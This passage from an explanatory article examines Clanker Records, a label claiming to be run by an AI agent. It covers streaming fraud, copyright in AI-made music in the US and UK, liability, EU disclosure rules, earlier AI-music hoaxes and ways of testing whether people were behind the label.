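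Playing a song isn't a crime, but using bots to do it on a paid service can be, because the service pays out on the assumption that people are listening and whoever set up the bots knows they aren't.

Michael Smith, from North Carolina, used bots to stream hundreds of thousands of AI songs billions of times, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which means planning with others to obtain money by deception using electronic communications. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, the US Department of Justice announced in *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The maximum was five years, and prosecutors had asked for closer to four.

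Smith made about $8 million between 2017 and 2024. When streaming services noticed suspicious activity and questioned him, he lied. He later agreed to give up the money. Cooke reports that Smith was the first streaming fraudster convicted in the US, though Denmark had already prosecuted one.

Under the usual formula, nearly all of Smith's $8 million would otherwise have gone to other people's music. His lawyers argued that the scheme hadn't really affected artists or songwriters, which is plausible for any one artist, who may have lost a few dollars or less, but much less plausible for all of them together.

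In a statement on the case, the US Attorney condemned both the "automated bots in the place of consumers" and the "fake songs in the place of creativity". The bots mattered more, because if people had chosen to play Smith's songs, Spotify's present rules would entitle him to royalties, however little creativity was involved. Bots playing songs by human musicians would divert money in the same way, and on Deezer they apparently do so more often than bots playing AI-generated songs.

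As Cross describes it, Clanker's week of listening for agents worked differently. The label announced that its audience would be software, and nobody has reported that it collected royalties for the plays. Agents that download the album from a website don't draw money from a shared royalty pool, so other musicians lose no income, however many agents download it.

It would not be acceptable, however, for the label to send those agents to play the album repeatedly on Spotify. Spotify would count them as listeners and pay Clanker money that would otherwise go to other labels. Announcing the plan on Moltbook wouldn't change this, because Spotify and the other labels wouldn't have agreed to it.

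A person might also ask an agent to play the CWA album while they cook, in which case a human would be listening even though software started the album.

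## Who owns the recordings and who answers for the label

Whoever uploads a record normally has to tell the distributor who holds the rights to it. It isn't clear that anyone holds the rights to CWA's album. Copyright lets its owner stop other people from copying a work, or charge them for permission. It usually belongs first to the author, and if Clanker's email is accurate, the album has no human author.

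Neither Simpson nor Cross reports where the label is based, and the answer differs between countries.

### The Creativity Machine

The leading US case is about a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register it with the US Copyright Office. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had created it autonomously. The Office refused because no human had made the picture.

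Thaler sued and lost. In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), holding that the Copyright Act of 1976 requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. That leaves the ruling in force, but the Court could still consider the question in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

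The Act doesn't define "author", so the judges worked out the meaning from its other rules. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, but a machine can't own property. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a machine has no life. Some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, transferring a copyright takes a signature, and joint authors have to intend to combine their work. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that have owners.

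Many human authors don't fit all of these rules either. Some have no children, and married women in the 19th century could be authors even when the law barred them from owning property. The judges acknowledged this and relied on the rules as a whole, and on the fact that the Copyright Office has required human authors since 1973. This is a reasonable reading of a 1976 law, though it doesn't settle what the law ought to be.

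Thaler also argued that an AI's owner could count as its employer, an argument that might appeal to a record label. Under US law, an employer counts as the author of work that its staff produce. The trial court answered that an employer can only take over a right that exists, and that the machine's picture had no copyright to take over.

Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the courts to decide it. The Wolters Kluwer legal blog post *Thaler v. Perlmutter* therefore predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect, because applicants can name a person as the author instead. But that person must have contributed something creative.

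Clanker's email would complicate a claim that people wrote the album. Its statement that there were no humans in the creative chain closely resembles what Thaler wrote on his registration form, and the Copyright Office held him to it. Clanker made its statement in a press release rather than on a registration form, and if people secretly wrote the album, they own what they wrote. But anyone they sued for copying it would certainly cite the email in their defense.

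### What a little human work would protect

A recorded song can have two copyrights, one in the composition (the melody and lyrics) and one in the recording. If software made all of CWA's album, the album probably has neither in the US. Anyone there could then copy or sample it without paying the label.

Human help could change that, depending on the kind of help. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that writing prompts is not enough with current tools. As a demonstration, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The cat appeared with its pipe, but a human hand was holding the newspaper. The same prompt then produced a very different picture. The Office reasons that the user supplied ideas and the software determined how they were expressed. It takes the same view of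 someone who revises a prompt hundreds of times or picks one result from many.

Jason Allen is challenging that view in a federal court in Colorado. He used more than 600 prompts to make a prizewinning picture and argues that an AI tool is like a camera, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough*. The Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer could be an author because he had posed his subject and arranged the costume and draperies. Allen's case was still undecided in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). A Beijing court sided with a user in 2023 over a picture that took more than 150 prompts and some later adjustments.

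A win for Allen would help someone who spent a weekend refining CWA's songs with prompts much more than it would help an operator whose agent wrote the prompts.

A person who wrote the lyrics would own them, even if a generator supplied the voice. A person who only chose and ordered the thirteen tracks might own that selection and order, since the Office protects creative arrangements of AI material. That right would be very limited, because others could still copy any one song. If the running order follows N.W.A's CD, the label couldn't claim the order as its own.

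Without copyright, the label would lose some income. In the US, streaming services pay for compositions through a blanket licence, and the Copyright Office has said that songs without a human author don't qualify. The label might still be paid for the recordings, since that depends on contracts with the distributor and the services.

### The British rule on computer-generated works

UK copyright covers writing, drama, music and art generated by a computer with no human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as its author, and the copyright lasts 50 years.

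Under this rule, a "person" can be a company but not an AI agent. The best candidate for author of CWA's lyrics and melodies is probably the operator who set up the agent and paid for the generator. The generator's maker also made some of the arrangements for creating them, though it would have known nothing about the idea of robots from Crompton. If Clanker really had no operator, the lyrics and melodies might have no author, because the rule was written for works without human authors but still requires a person who arranged their creation.

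The rule may also contradict itself. It applies only to original works, and courts now define originality as an author's own intellectual creation, reflecting personal choices. It's hard to see how a work with no human author could meet that test. In its March 2026 *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the UK Government doubts that a court would treat the rule as meaningless, but admits that nobody knows how it would work.

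The government proposes to remove the rule because it has found little evidence that anyone uses it. In its online survey, 78% of those who answered the question opposed keeping the rule. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) describes removal as likely but deferred while the government monitors the rule's use.

Without section 9(3), the label would still have some protection, because British law protects sound recordings separately. This protection is meant to reward the producer's investment and doesn't require creativity, so recordings of birdsong and recordings from a song generator both qualify. As under section 9(3), the producer is whoever made the necessary arrangements.

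| How the album was made | US | UK now | UK without section 9(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the lyrics and software did the rest | Lyrics | Lyrics and recordings, possibly melodies | Lyrics and recordings |
| Software made the songs, and a person chose and ordered them | Possibly the selection and order | Recordings, possibly everything else | Recordings, possibly the selection and order |
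| Software did everything for an operator | Nothing | Recordings, possibly lyrics and melodies | Recordings |
| Software did everything with no operator | Nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

The less humans are involved in Clanker Records, the less the label may own. In the US, it owns no recordings made without human creative input. In the UK, it could own them if a person or company is responsible for the agent, though having such an owner would undermine any claim that the label had no human operator.

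### The case for protecting AI works

Supporters of copyright for works like this album told the Copyright Office that protection would encourage more works, which the public could enjoy however they were made. Ryan Abbott, who argued Thaler's appeal, suggested presuming that an AI system's owner is the author of its output. Applying that presumption to CWA would require deciding whether the author is the owner of the agent or the owner of the song generator.

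The operator pays the bills and may well want an incentive. Opponents often overlook this when they reply that software needs no incentive to work. A better objection is that copyright helps people recover what they spend on works that others can copy cheaply, and an album made with a song generator costs very little. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told the Copyright Office that the hope of owning outputs drives little or no innovation in generative AI. OpenAI told the British government that losing section 9(3) wouldn't affect the company.

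The Copyright Office also worries that cheap AI works will crowd out human ones. Universal Music Group had told the office that an estimated 170 million AI tracks threatened to dilute musicians' royalties.

Supporters have a stronger point about uncertainty, since a business can't easily license a song it may not own, but a clear rule against protection would also remove that uncertainty. Supporters also warn that AI companies and creators could move to countries with more generous laws. The Copyright Office replied in 2025 that no clear gap between countries had emerged, though the Beijing ruling suggests that one could.

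A shorter right would be a compromise, and some respondents to the British consultation suggested a term of two to ten years. Two years would be long enough for an album that was in the news for about a week.

Under the present US rule, an operator who leaves everything to software gets no copyright if they admit it, but may get one by falsely claiming to have written the choruses, which is hard to check. Clanker publicly gave up that option by claiming to have no humans. Perhaps it cared more about attention than ownership, or nobody there had thought about copyright.

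### Why nobody can sue the agent

Only legal persons, meaning human beings and certain organizations, can own property, make contracts and appear in court. Statutes give companies these powers, but people have to set a company up and act for it. Neither US nor British law gives AI agents these powers. The D.C. Circuit noted that machines lack the legal capacity to sign, and the Copyright Office says in its report that AI systems can't enter into binding contracts.

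An agent can commit its operator to a contract by clicking "I agree". The E-SIGN Act, a US law from 2000, allows contracts to be made through "electronic agents" if their actions are legally attributable to the person being bound. Someone who gave an agent a password and told it to release an album would have trouble denying responsibility for an ordinary distribution contract. A deal far outside the instructions, such as a ten-year lease on a studio, would be easier to dispute.

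A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

Clanker's email calls AI "the management", but a court would look for the person or company that the management works for.

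### If a track copied another song

If one of CWA's choruses reproduced the melody and words of a protected song, the label could infringe that song's copyright even if it owned no rights in its own album. US copyright requires a human author, but the owner of the copied song doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to copy it. For a registered song, a court can usually award at least $750 without proof of loss. The label would need 375,000 streams to earn that much at a fifth of a cent per stream.

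The operator would be the natural defendant but might argue that they didn't copy the song. US courts often require a deliberate act by the person who copied, and this operator may have been asleep when the agent generated and uploaded the track. Other legal theories hold people responsible for another person's infringement, but an agent isn't legally a person. That could mean nobody copied the song, but a court would probably avoid that result by treating the agent as the operator's tool, which is how the Copyright Act already treats machines.

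The song's owner could also sue the company that made the generator. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the two sides disagree about a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited when internet providers are liable for other people's infringement. In December 2025 a New York judge let claims over infringing AI output proceed against OpenAI, as Sookman explains in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*.

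The owner would still have to show that the songs were too alike. A freelance artist sued the publisher Hachette, claiming it had used AI to derive book covers from his work. A judge dismissed the claims for now because the artist hadn't shown substantial similarity, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

### The parody title and the name CWA

Neither Simpson nor Cross reports a complaint from N.W.A's members or labels. Any complaint would probably be about trademarks, because US copyright doesn't cover short titles such as *Straight Outta Compton*. Trademark law protects names that buyers use to identify who made something, and can also stop others from weakening a famous name.

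*Straight Outta Crompton* is probably a legally safer joke than "CWA". US courts give the titles of artistic works a lot of freedom, as long as they don't mislead people about who made the works. The label releases music under the name "CWA", so that name works more like a brand. In a 2023 case about a dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's bottle, the Supreme Court ruled that parodies used as brands don't get that freedom. N.W.A's side would still normally have to show that buyers were likely to be confused, and confusion seems unlikely when the act advertises itself as robots.

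Copying N.W.A's lyrics or music would be riskier. In a 1994 case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", the US Supreme Court accepted that a commercial parody can be fair use, which needs no permission. A parody that comments on the original has a better defence than one that borrows it to joke about something else. CWA could equally be making fun of N.W.A or using N.W.A to make fun of AI. British law also has an exception for parody if the use is fair.

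An AI author might not weaken the parody defence much. The Court asked whether people could reasonably perceive a parody, which doesn't require proof that the author had a sense of humour.

### The duty to disclose AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. It also requires providers of systems that generate synthetic sound, pictures, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect.

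Another rule in Article 50 covers deepfakes, including fake recordings that could be mistaken for a real person. Anyone who uses AI to make one must disclose that, although an obviously satirical work can do so in a way that doesn't interfere with the audience's enjoyment. A CWA track that clones an N.W.A member's voice might need such a notice, but one with an invented robot voice probably wouldn't.

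These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market extra time to start marking their output.

Clanker's email arrived in May, before these rules applied, and disclosed that an AI had written it. If the label's agent wrote to journalists in the EU today, the same disclosure would probably satisfy the rule on interacting with people. The duty to mark the recordings would fall mainly on the company behind the song generator. The UK had no labelling rule when the government published its report in March.

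## Whether people were behind it: earlier cases and how to test the claim

That disclosure would have been false if a person wrote the email. People promoting music have misled the public before by exaggerating or hiding what AI did.

### A robot rapper and the man who voiced it

Capitol Records signed FN Meka, an animated robot rapper with ten million TikTok followers, in August 2022. A year earlier, Anthony Martini, of the company behind FN Meka, had claimed that a human performed the vocals but AI wrote the lyrics and music. The company's software supposedly analysed popular songs and recommended words, chords, melodies and tempos. Kahn and Oreskovic (2022) repeated Martini's claim in *Capitol Records’ new A.I. artist could signal the future*, but warned that outsiders could not tell how much of the music came from AI.

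Capitol dropped FN Meka within days, after activists called the character an amalgamation of gross stereotypes of Black artists. The label apologized for signing the project "without asking enough questions about equity and the creative process behind it" (Fortune, 2022).

The Houston rapper Kyle The Hooligan then came forward. In Vice's *We Spoke to the Actual Artist Behind FN Meka*, he says he wrote and performed the character's first three songs, with his voice pitched up and no AI. He says he expected a share in the character and was never paid. XXL reports that he also played the raw files of two of the songs, which few people besides the performer or the company would have had.

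Martini soon said that humans had always written and performed the vocals, and that his remarks about AI were "meant to create intrigue" (Malt, 2022, *FN Meka spokesperson Anthony Martini quits project*). This is strong evidence that people wrote and sang the words, because Martini was contradicting his own publicity. It doesn't establish whether software suggested any of the chords or melodies. The Fader (2022) reported that the rapper on "Florida Water", the only single Capitol released, was still unidentified.

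FN Meka's story was discredited because the company had fallen out with someone who held the original recordings. If one person made CWA's album alone with a song generator, there would be no unpaid rapper who could expose them.

### The Velvet Sundown and its false spokesman

The Velvet Sundown misled people in the opposite way, by presenting itself as a human band. The folk-rock group appeared on Spotify in June 2025, released two albums 15 days apart and soon had about a million monthly listeners. Its profile named four musicians, but nobody could find any trace of them elsewhere, and one publicity photo showed the drummer twice.

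An X account in the name of the band The Velvet Sundown insisted that the band never used AI. On 2 July the man who ran the account, calling himself Andrew Frelon, told *Rolling Stone* that the band had used Suno and was an "art hoax". Another account in the band's name then disowned him. The next day Frelon admitted that he had no connection to the band and had been tricking journalists. According to The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown's AI saga is 2025's weirdest music story* (2025), the band partly settled the question on 5 July by describing itself as "a synthetic music project guided by human creative direction".

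The band's Spotify profile offered a fairly simple way to tell the two accounts apart. MusicRadar's *This is exactly what artists have been worried about* treats the second account as genuine because the profile linked to it, and only someone with access to the profile could have added the link. Frelon's account had more followers but no such link. Bullshit Hunting's *A Free OSINT Lesson* points out that Frelon told *The Washington Post* and *Rolling Stone* very different stories, so the publications could have caught him by comparing what he had told them.

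Frelon's full confession, which the newsletter Webworm reprinted in *Rolling Stone Gets Hoaxed About a Hoax*, is the best account of how to fake this kind of publicity. He had ChatGPT write an angry series of posts accusing journalists of never contacting the band. When reporters did get in touch, he asked each one for a deadline and replied about an hour before it, which left little time for checking. ChatGPT wrote most of the replies under his guidance, and he edited them to sound more human.

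He also "liked" every reply to his posts and every mention of the band. Many people concluded that the account was a bot, but he was doing this by hand. If Clanker answers its email at odd hours or suspiciously fast, that may be just as misleading as evidence of automation.

Frelon's confession did not end the confusion. *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard* (Tobitt, 2025) identifies him as Tim Boucher, an artist and web-safety specialist in Quebec whose identity the Canadian broadcaster CBC had checked by video call. Two weeks after denying any part in the band, Boucher published a post, tagged as satire, claiming that he had made it. Futurism had already named Frelon as the band's creator based on the *Rolling Stone* interview. Boucher later complained on his blog that readers, including journalists, had misread the CBC's article about him as revealing the band's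 creator.

The real maker was still unknown by February 2026, according to *The Velvet Sundown* (2026), an episode of the podcast Chameleon that retraces the search. A self-declared manager had appeared on a farm in Vermont and answered questions in riddles. The CBC reporter who knew the case best was convinced that Boucher was not responsible, but admitted that he could not prove it.

The band's admission that humans directed it is believable, since its makers gained little by saying so. But they are still anonymous, and no outsider has confirmed which parts of the work the software did.

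Boucher also made a claim like Clanker's. In 2025 *Wired* and other publications withdrew articles by Margaux Blanchard, a fake freelance journalist. Boucher wrote that Blanchard was his experiment with an AI agent that found or invented trends and pitched them to editors "mostly without intervention". Tobitt notes that he tagged this post as satire and fiction. The post may have been an honest account, an exaggeration or an attempt to take credit for somebody else's fraud.

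In a less mysterious case from the same article, an editor at *City AM Magazine* grew suspicious of a supposedly American freelancer and traced him to Nairobi. There, a man admitted in a video interview that he used AI to write email pitches under a false name. He had chosen the job himself and needed the money.

### Acts whose makers are known

Other AI acts never claimed to operate without humans. Hallwood Media's "human music designer", imoliver, is Oliver McCann. TechRound reports that McCann doesn't sing or play an instrument, but often generates up to 100 versions of a song before choosing one.

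Xania Monet, an invented R&B singer, has a human lyricist. The Decoder's *AI artist Xania Monet signs $3 million record deal with Hallwood Media* names her as Telisha Jones, a designer from Mississippi who uses Suno to turn her words into songs. Monet's manager said that about 90% of the lyrics draw on Jones's own experiences. Most of the evidence for this division of labour comes from Jones and her business partners. Their account is plausible, but they have a reason to stress her part, because US copyright would protect her lyrics more clearly than the rest of the songs.

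Monet won four prizes at the first AI Music Awards in November 2026. *Xania Monet Wins Four at the First AI Music Awards* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes the hosts' tribute to "the human artists whose voice, taste, and soul are all over this work". Successful AI acts now tend to advertise the people behind them, so Clanker's boast of having none is unusual even within AI music.

KLEM Kolectiv is harder to classify because its members are anonymous. Music Week's *Alcopop! Records reveal landmark signing of AI act KLEM Kolectiv* reports that Alcopop! was the first UK-based independent label to sign an AI act, and that a second single credited a vocalist called Day-V. The members have not been publicly identified since, but Alcopop! probably knows who they are, because it presumably had to make its contract with somebody.

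Some AI record labels are open about their founders too. Zinstrel describes the new labels of 2026 as scrappy operations that charismatic creators are building from scratch. The producer Timbaland had started his own AI label by July 2025. Caution! Neuromodern!, which releases music by many AI bands, was less open. Tuned Up's *Who's Behind All These AI Bands?* traced it to a man with other business interests in AI music, and guessed that the albums might be a demonstration of some AI tool or background music for games. Even after identifying him, the article couldn't establish how much a human had to do with the bands' biographies.

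The closest match to CWA's album may be an April Fools' joke. Five weeks before Clanker's email, the marketing writer Christopher Penn released a country album under his own name, based on his newsletter. Penn (2026) explains in *April Fools 2026* that he gave 13 issues to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, along with a recipe and checklists. The agent prepared a song from each issue for Suno to perform and finished with the cover. CWA's album also has 13 songs, so the fact that N.W.A's CD does too may mean little. One person with an agent could evidently make a joke album that spring.

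### Why these cases can't supply the odds

People may well have been behind Clanker Records, as they were behind nearly all of these acts. But the list is weak evidence for that, because it would look much the same even if some labels really had been running themselves.

A hidden person can be discovered. Kyle The Hooligan could play his recordings, and an editor could find a freelancer in Nairobi. Hidden performers were common long before AI. Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* gives the example of Martha Wash, who sang on C+C Music Factory's "Everybody Dance Now" while the group kept her out of sight. But if a label truthfully claimed to have no humans in its daily work, there would be nobody to come forward, and the case would remain unsolved.

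For example, suppose 20 labels claim to have no people, and the claim is true for ten of them. If reporters expose four of the false claims and can't settle the other 16 cases, all four solved cases will involve hidden people, even though half the claims were true.

None of the earlier acts claimed that an agent ran the business, and FN Meka predates the software that would have made such a claim possible. FN Meka's company admitted that the voice was human, The Velvet Sundown's makers conceded that they directed the project, and imoliver's label advertised him as human. By May 2026 agents were submitting songs to Claw-fm and running a shop, so an AI-run label was more plausible than a year earlier.

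Public suspicion isn't a reliable guide to whether people were behind it either. *Is 2026 the fakest year in music?* (Gomez Sarmiento, 2026) describes a year of quarrels over authenticity in which people called even an indie favourite a "psyop".

The earlier cases show that a press statement about AI is poor evidence of how the music was made, even when it comes from a company with a record deal. They also show that a confession can be as false as the original claim.

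### Three ways to produce the same email

There are three main explanations for what reporters saw of Clanker Records:

- **People posing as an agent.** They planned the campaign, answered the email themselves and built the website, perhaps with a chatbot to help with the wording. They may have made an album with a song generator, or no album at all.
- **People directing an agent.** An agent did much of the work, such as writing lyrics, requesting songs and drafting email. People supplied ideas, chose between results or approved messages along the way.
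- **An agent left to run.** Someone set up the system, gave it a goal and some accounts, and made no further decisions about the release.

Clanker's email would be true in its natural sense only if an agent had been left to run by itself. But the cases are not always easy to tell apart. Frelon was a person posing as a band, but ChatGPT wrote most of his email. An owner who revises an agent's instructions every week, as many owners on Moltbook do, might sincerely say that the agent runs by itself.

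Simpson's two theories are that a pair of geeks or the KLF were behind the label, and both involve people posing as an agent. The KLF's two members, Bill Drummond and Jimmy Cauty, once took a deliberately silly record to number one under another name, then published a manual for doing the same without any talent. Simpson doesn't say why she named them, but an insulting hoax about a label without musicians would suit them, since they told musicians in the manual to "stop playing your instrument" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2017).

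That resemblance is a reason to ask the duo, but it is weak evidence that they did it. The KLF are so famous that anyone planning a music prank, or any language model, could have learned from them.

### How well each explanation fits the facts

Most of the reported facts fit all three explanations about equally well.

| Reported fact | People posing as an agent | People directing an agent | An agent left to run |
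|---|---|---|---|
| An email in the first person from an "AI agent" | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The N.W.A parody | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A preview link that led to an insult | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A countdown and a week for agents only | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Bots reviewing the album, according to Cross | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No reporter describes hearing a song | Fits well | Fits less well | Fits less well |
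| No listing found on a streaming service | Fits well | Fits less well | Fits well |
| Nobody seems to have taken credit | Fits less well | Fits | Fits |

The email's wording suggests that a language model wrote it. The longest sentence quoted from it says that Clanker is "not AI as a tool for human artists" and then says what it is instead, a contrast that chatbots use very often. But people also write like that, and people posing as an agent would have good reason to use a chatbot.

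Someone could run the complete email through an AI-text detector. Press Gazette ran messages from the supposed Margaux Blanchard through one called Pangram, which classified a long message as AI-written with 99% certainty and several shorter ones as human. A similar test of Clanker's email would show whether software or a person probably wrote it, but not who decided to send it.

The jokes also don't show whether a person or an AI agent wrote them. *Straight Outta Crompton* and the rude page behind the CAPTCHA are funny and slightly childish, as a person's jokes might be, but an agent instructed to be rude to people could have come up with both and built the page. Language models are trained on a great many parodies, and swapping a word in a famous title is one of the easier kinds of joke.

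Chatbots tend to be helpful by default, so an agent told only to get good reviews would probably have sent Music Ally the album. The insult therefore suggests that someone either wrote it or gave the agent a hostile character. Someone could have written that character before the launch and then left the agent to run on its own.

The lack of any description of the music is slightly more informative. People posing as an agent could get into the news with just an email and a website, so they might never have finished an album. The other two explanations usually involve real recordings, because making songs is among the easiest jobs to give an agent. But most of the reporting came before the human release date, and most albums by unknown acts are never described anyway.

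The lack of a listing on streaming services also counts a little against the idea that people were directing an agent towards a serious release. People who wanted an audience could have opened a distributor account in an afternoon. An agent left alone could have got stuck at the identity check, and pranksters might not have bothered.

The silence since May is ambiguous too. Whoever made The Velvet Sundown's records had still not come forward months later, despite having a much bigger audience. If Clanker has released nothing since CWA's album, that would count somewhat against an agent left to run, because software on a timer would keep going unless something stopped it. However, its operator could have lost interest and stopped paying for the model.

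### How far weak evidence should move an opinion

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how little such clues add. Suppose that, before looking at the details, someone gives a 10% chance that an agent was left to run and 90% that one of the other two explanations is right. Suppose too that the reported facts, taken together, are 1.5 times as likely if an agent was left to run as under either alternative. These numbers are invented for the example.

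The updated probability of an agent left to run is

(0.10 × 1.5) / (0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.15 / 1.05 ≈ 14%.

The evidence favours the agent explanation but raises its probability by only about four percentage points. Raising the probability to 50% would require evidence nine times as likely under that explanation as under the alternative, and raising it to 90% would require evidence 81 times as likely.

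The starting estimate affects the result more than the clues do. The same evidence would move someone from 1% to about 1.5%, or from 30% to about 39%. Two reasonable people could therefore read the same articles about Clanker and still disagree, solely because they started with different estimates.

The factor of 1.5 shouldn't be applied separately to every fact in the table. Five independent clues of that strength would raise a probability of 10% to about 46%, but Clanker's clues aren't independent. Whoever decided to pose as an agent would naturally write the email in the first person, put up a countdown for bots and set a trap for humans, so applying the factor to each of these would count one decision several times.

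A confession would also call for caution. Boucher's false claims show that people sometimes take credit for AI projects they didn't make, particularly when the real makers are silent. A reporter could ask anyone claiming to run Clanker to put an agreed word on the label's website, or to reply from the email address used to contact Music Ally. Passing either test would show that the person controls the site or mailbox now, but not what an agent did in May.

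### Records that could settle more

The most useful evidence would be the agent's complete, timestamped logs, including its prompts, the model's outputs, the tools it used and every message from a person. For the exchange with Music Ally, logs that supported the claim would show the request arriving, the model generating a reply and the reply going out, with no human instruction in between.

The logs would have to match records outside the operator's control, because the operator could edit the logs. Music Ally has its own copies of the emails, including timestamps and the servers they passed through. The company that supplied the model may have records of when the agent used it and how much text it processed. An operator could forge a log fairly easily, but making it match both sets of records would be much harder.

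Complete logs could show whether people directed an agent or left it to run, at least for the work the logs cover. The content of the human messages would matter more than their number. The email's claim would still mostly hold if people had sent twenty messages to restart a crashed program, but not if they had sent a single message suggesting a robot N.W.A. The logs wouldn't show work done elsewhere, such as a person changing the website through the hosting company, though the hosting company's access records might.

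Account and payment records would show who registered the web address, opened the mailbox and paid for the model and the song generator. They would almost certainly lead to a person or company, which would disprove any claim that the label had no operator. But they would be weak evidence of who did the work, since Andon Labs paid for everything in its shop and the agent still ordered the greeting cards.

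Those records could still help expose people posing as an agent. If the label never paid for an agent or a model during the campaign, and nobody could show that it had run free software on its own computer instead, the claim would look very weak.

The files behind the album would also be useful. Hypebot's *AI Music Disputes Need More Than a Label* (2026) advises musicians to keep source files and version histories in case of a dispute. For CWA, these might include rejected takes, lyric drafts and the prompts sent to the generator. They would help show how the songs developed and could reveal a human vocal track like the ones Kyle The Hooligan played. But without the agent's logs, the rejected takes wouldn't show who had rejected them.

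The agent's standing instructions would show whether CWA, the album title and the CAPTCHA were already planned when it started. The instructions would need a dated history of changes, because an operator could shorten them later to make the agent look more inventive.

Even short, genuine instructions wouldn't prove that nobody intervened afterwards. They would also leave out anything the operator told the agent in conversation.

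Finally, the operator could repeat the release in front of witnesses. The witnesses would start the same system with the same instructions and new accounts, keep the operator away for about a week, and record everything the system did. If the system wrote to journalists, built a website and produced thirteen songs without help, people could no longer dismiss the claim as technically impossible.

A supervised run would give only limited evidence about what happened in May. The witnesses would have to use the same model the label used then, since newer ones are much more capable. Success would show that the system could have run the release alone, but not that it did. A single failure could be bad luck, because an agent's results vary from one attempt to the next.

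Repeating the beginning of the run would be inexpensive and might reveal more. If the operator says that the agent invented CWA after being told only to start a label, the witnesses could give the same instruction to 30 fresh copies and see what they propose. If several proposed a robot parody of N.W.A, the operator's story would be believable. If none did, the chance of getting the idea on any single attempt would probably be below 10%. The agent could still have had the idea, but a person would be the better guess for its source.
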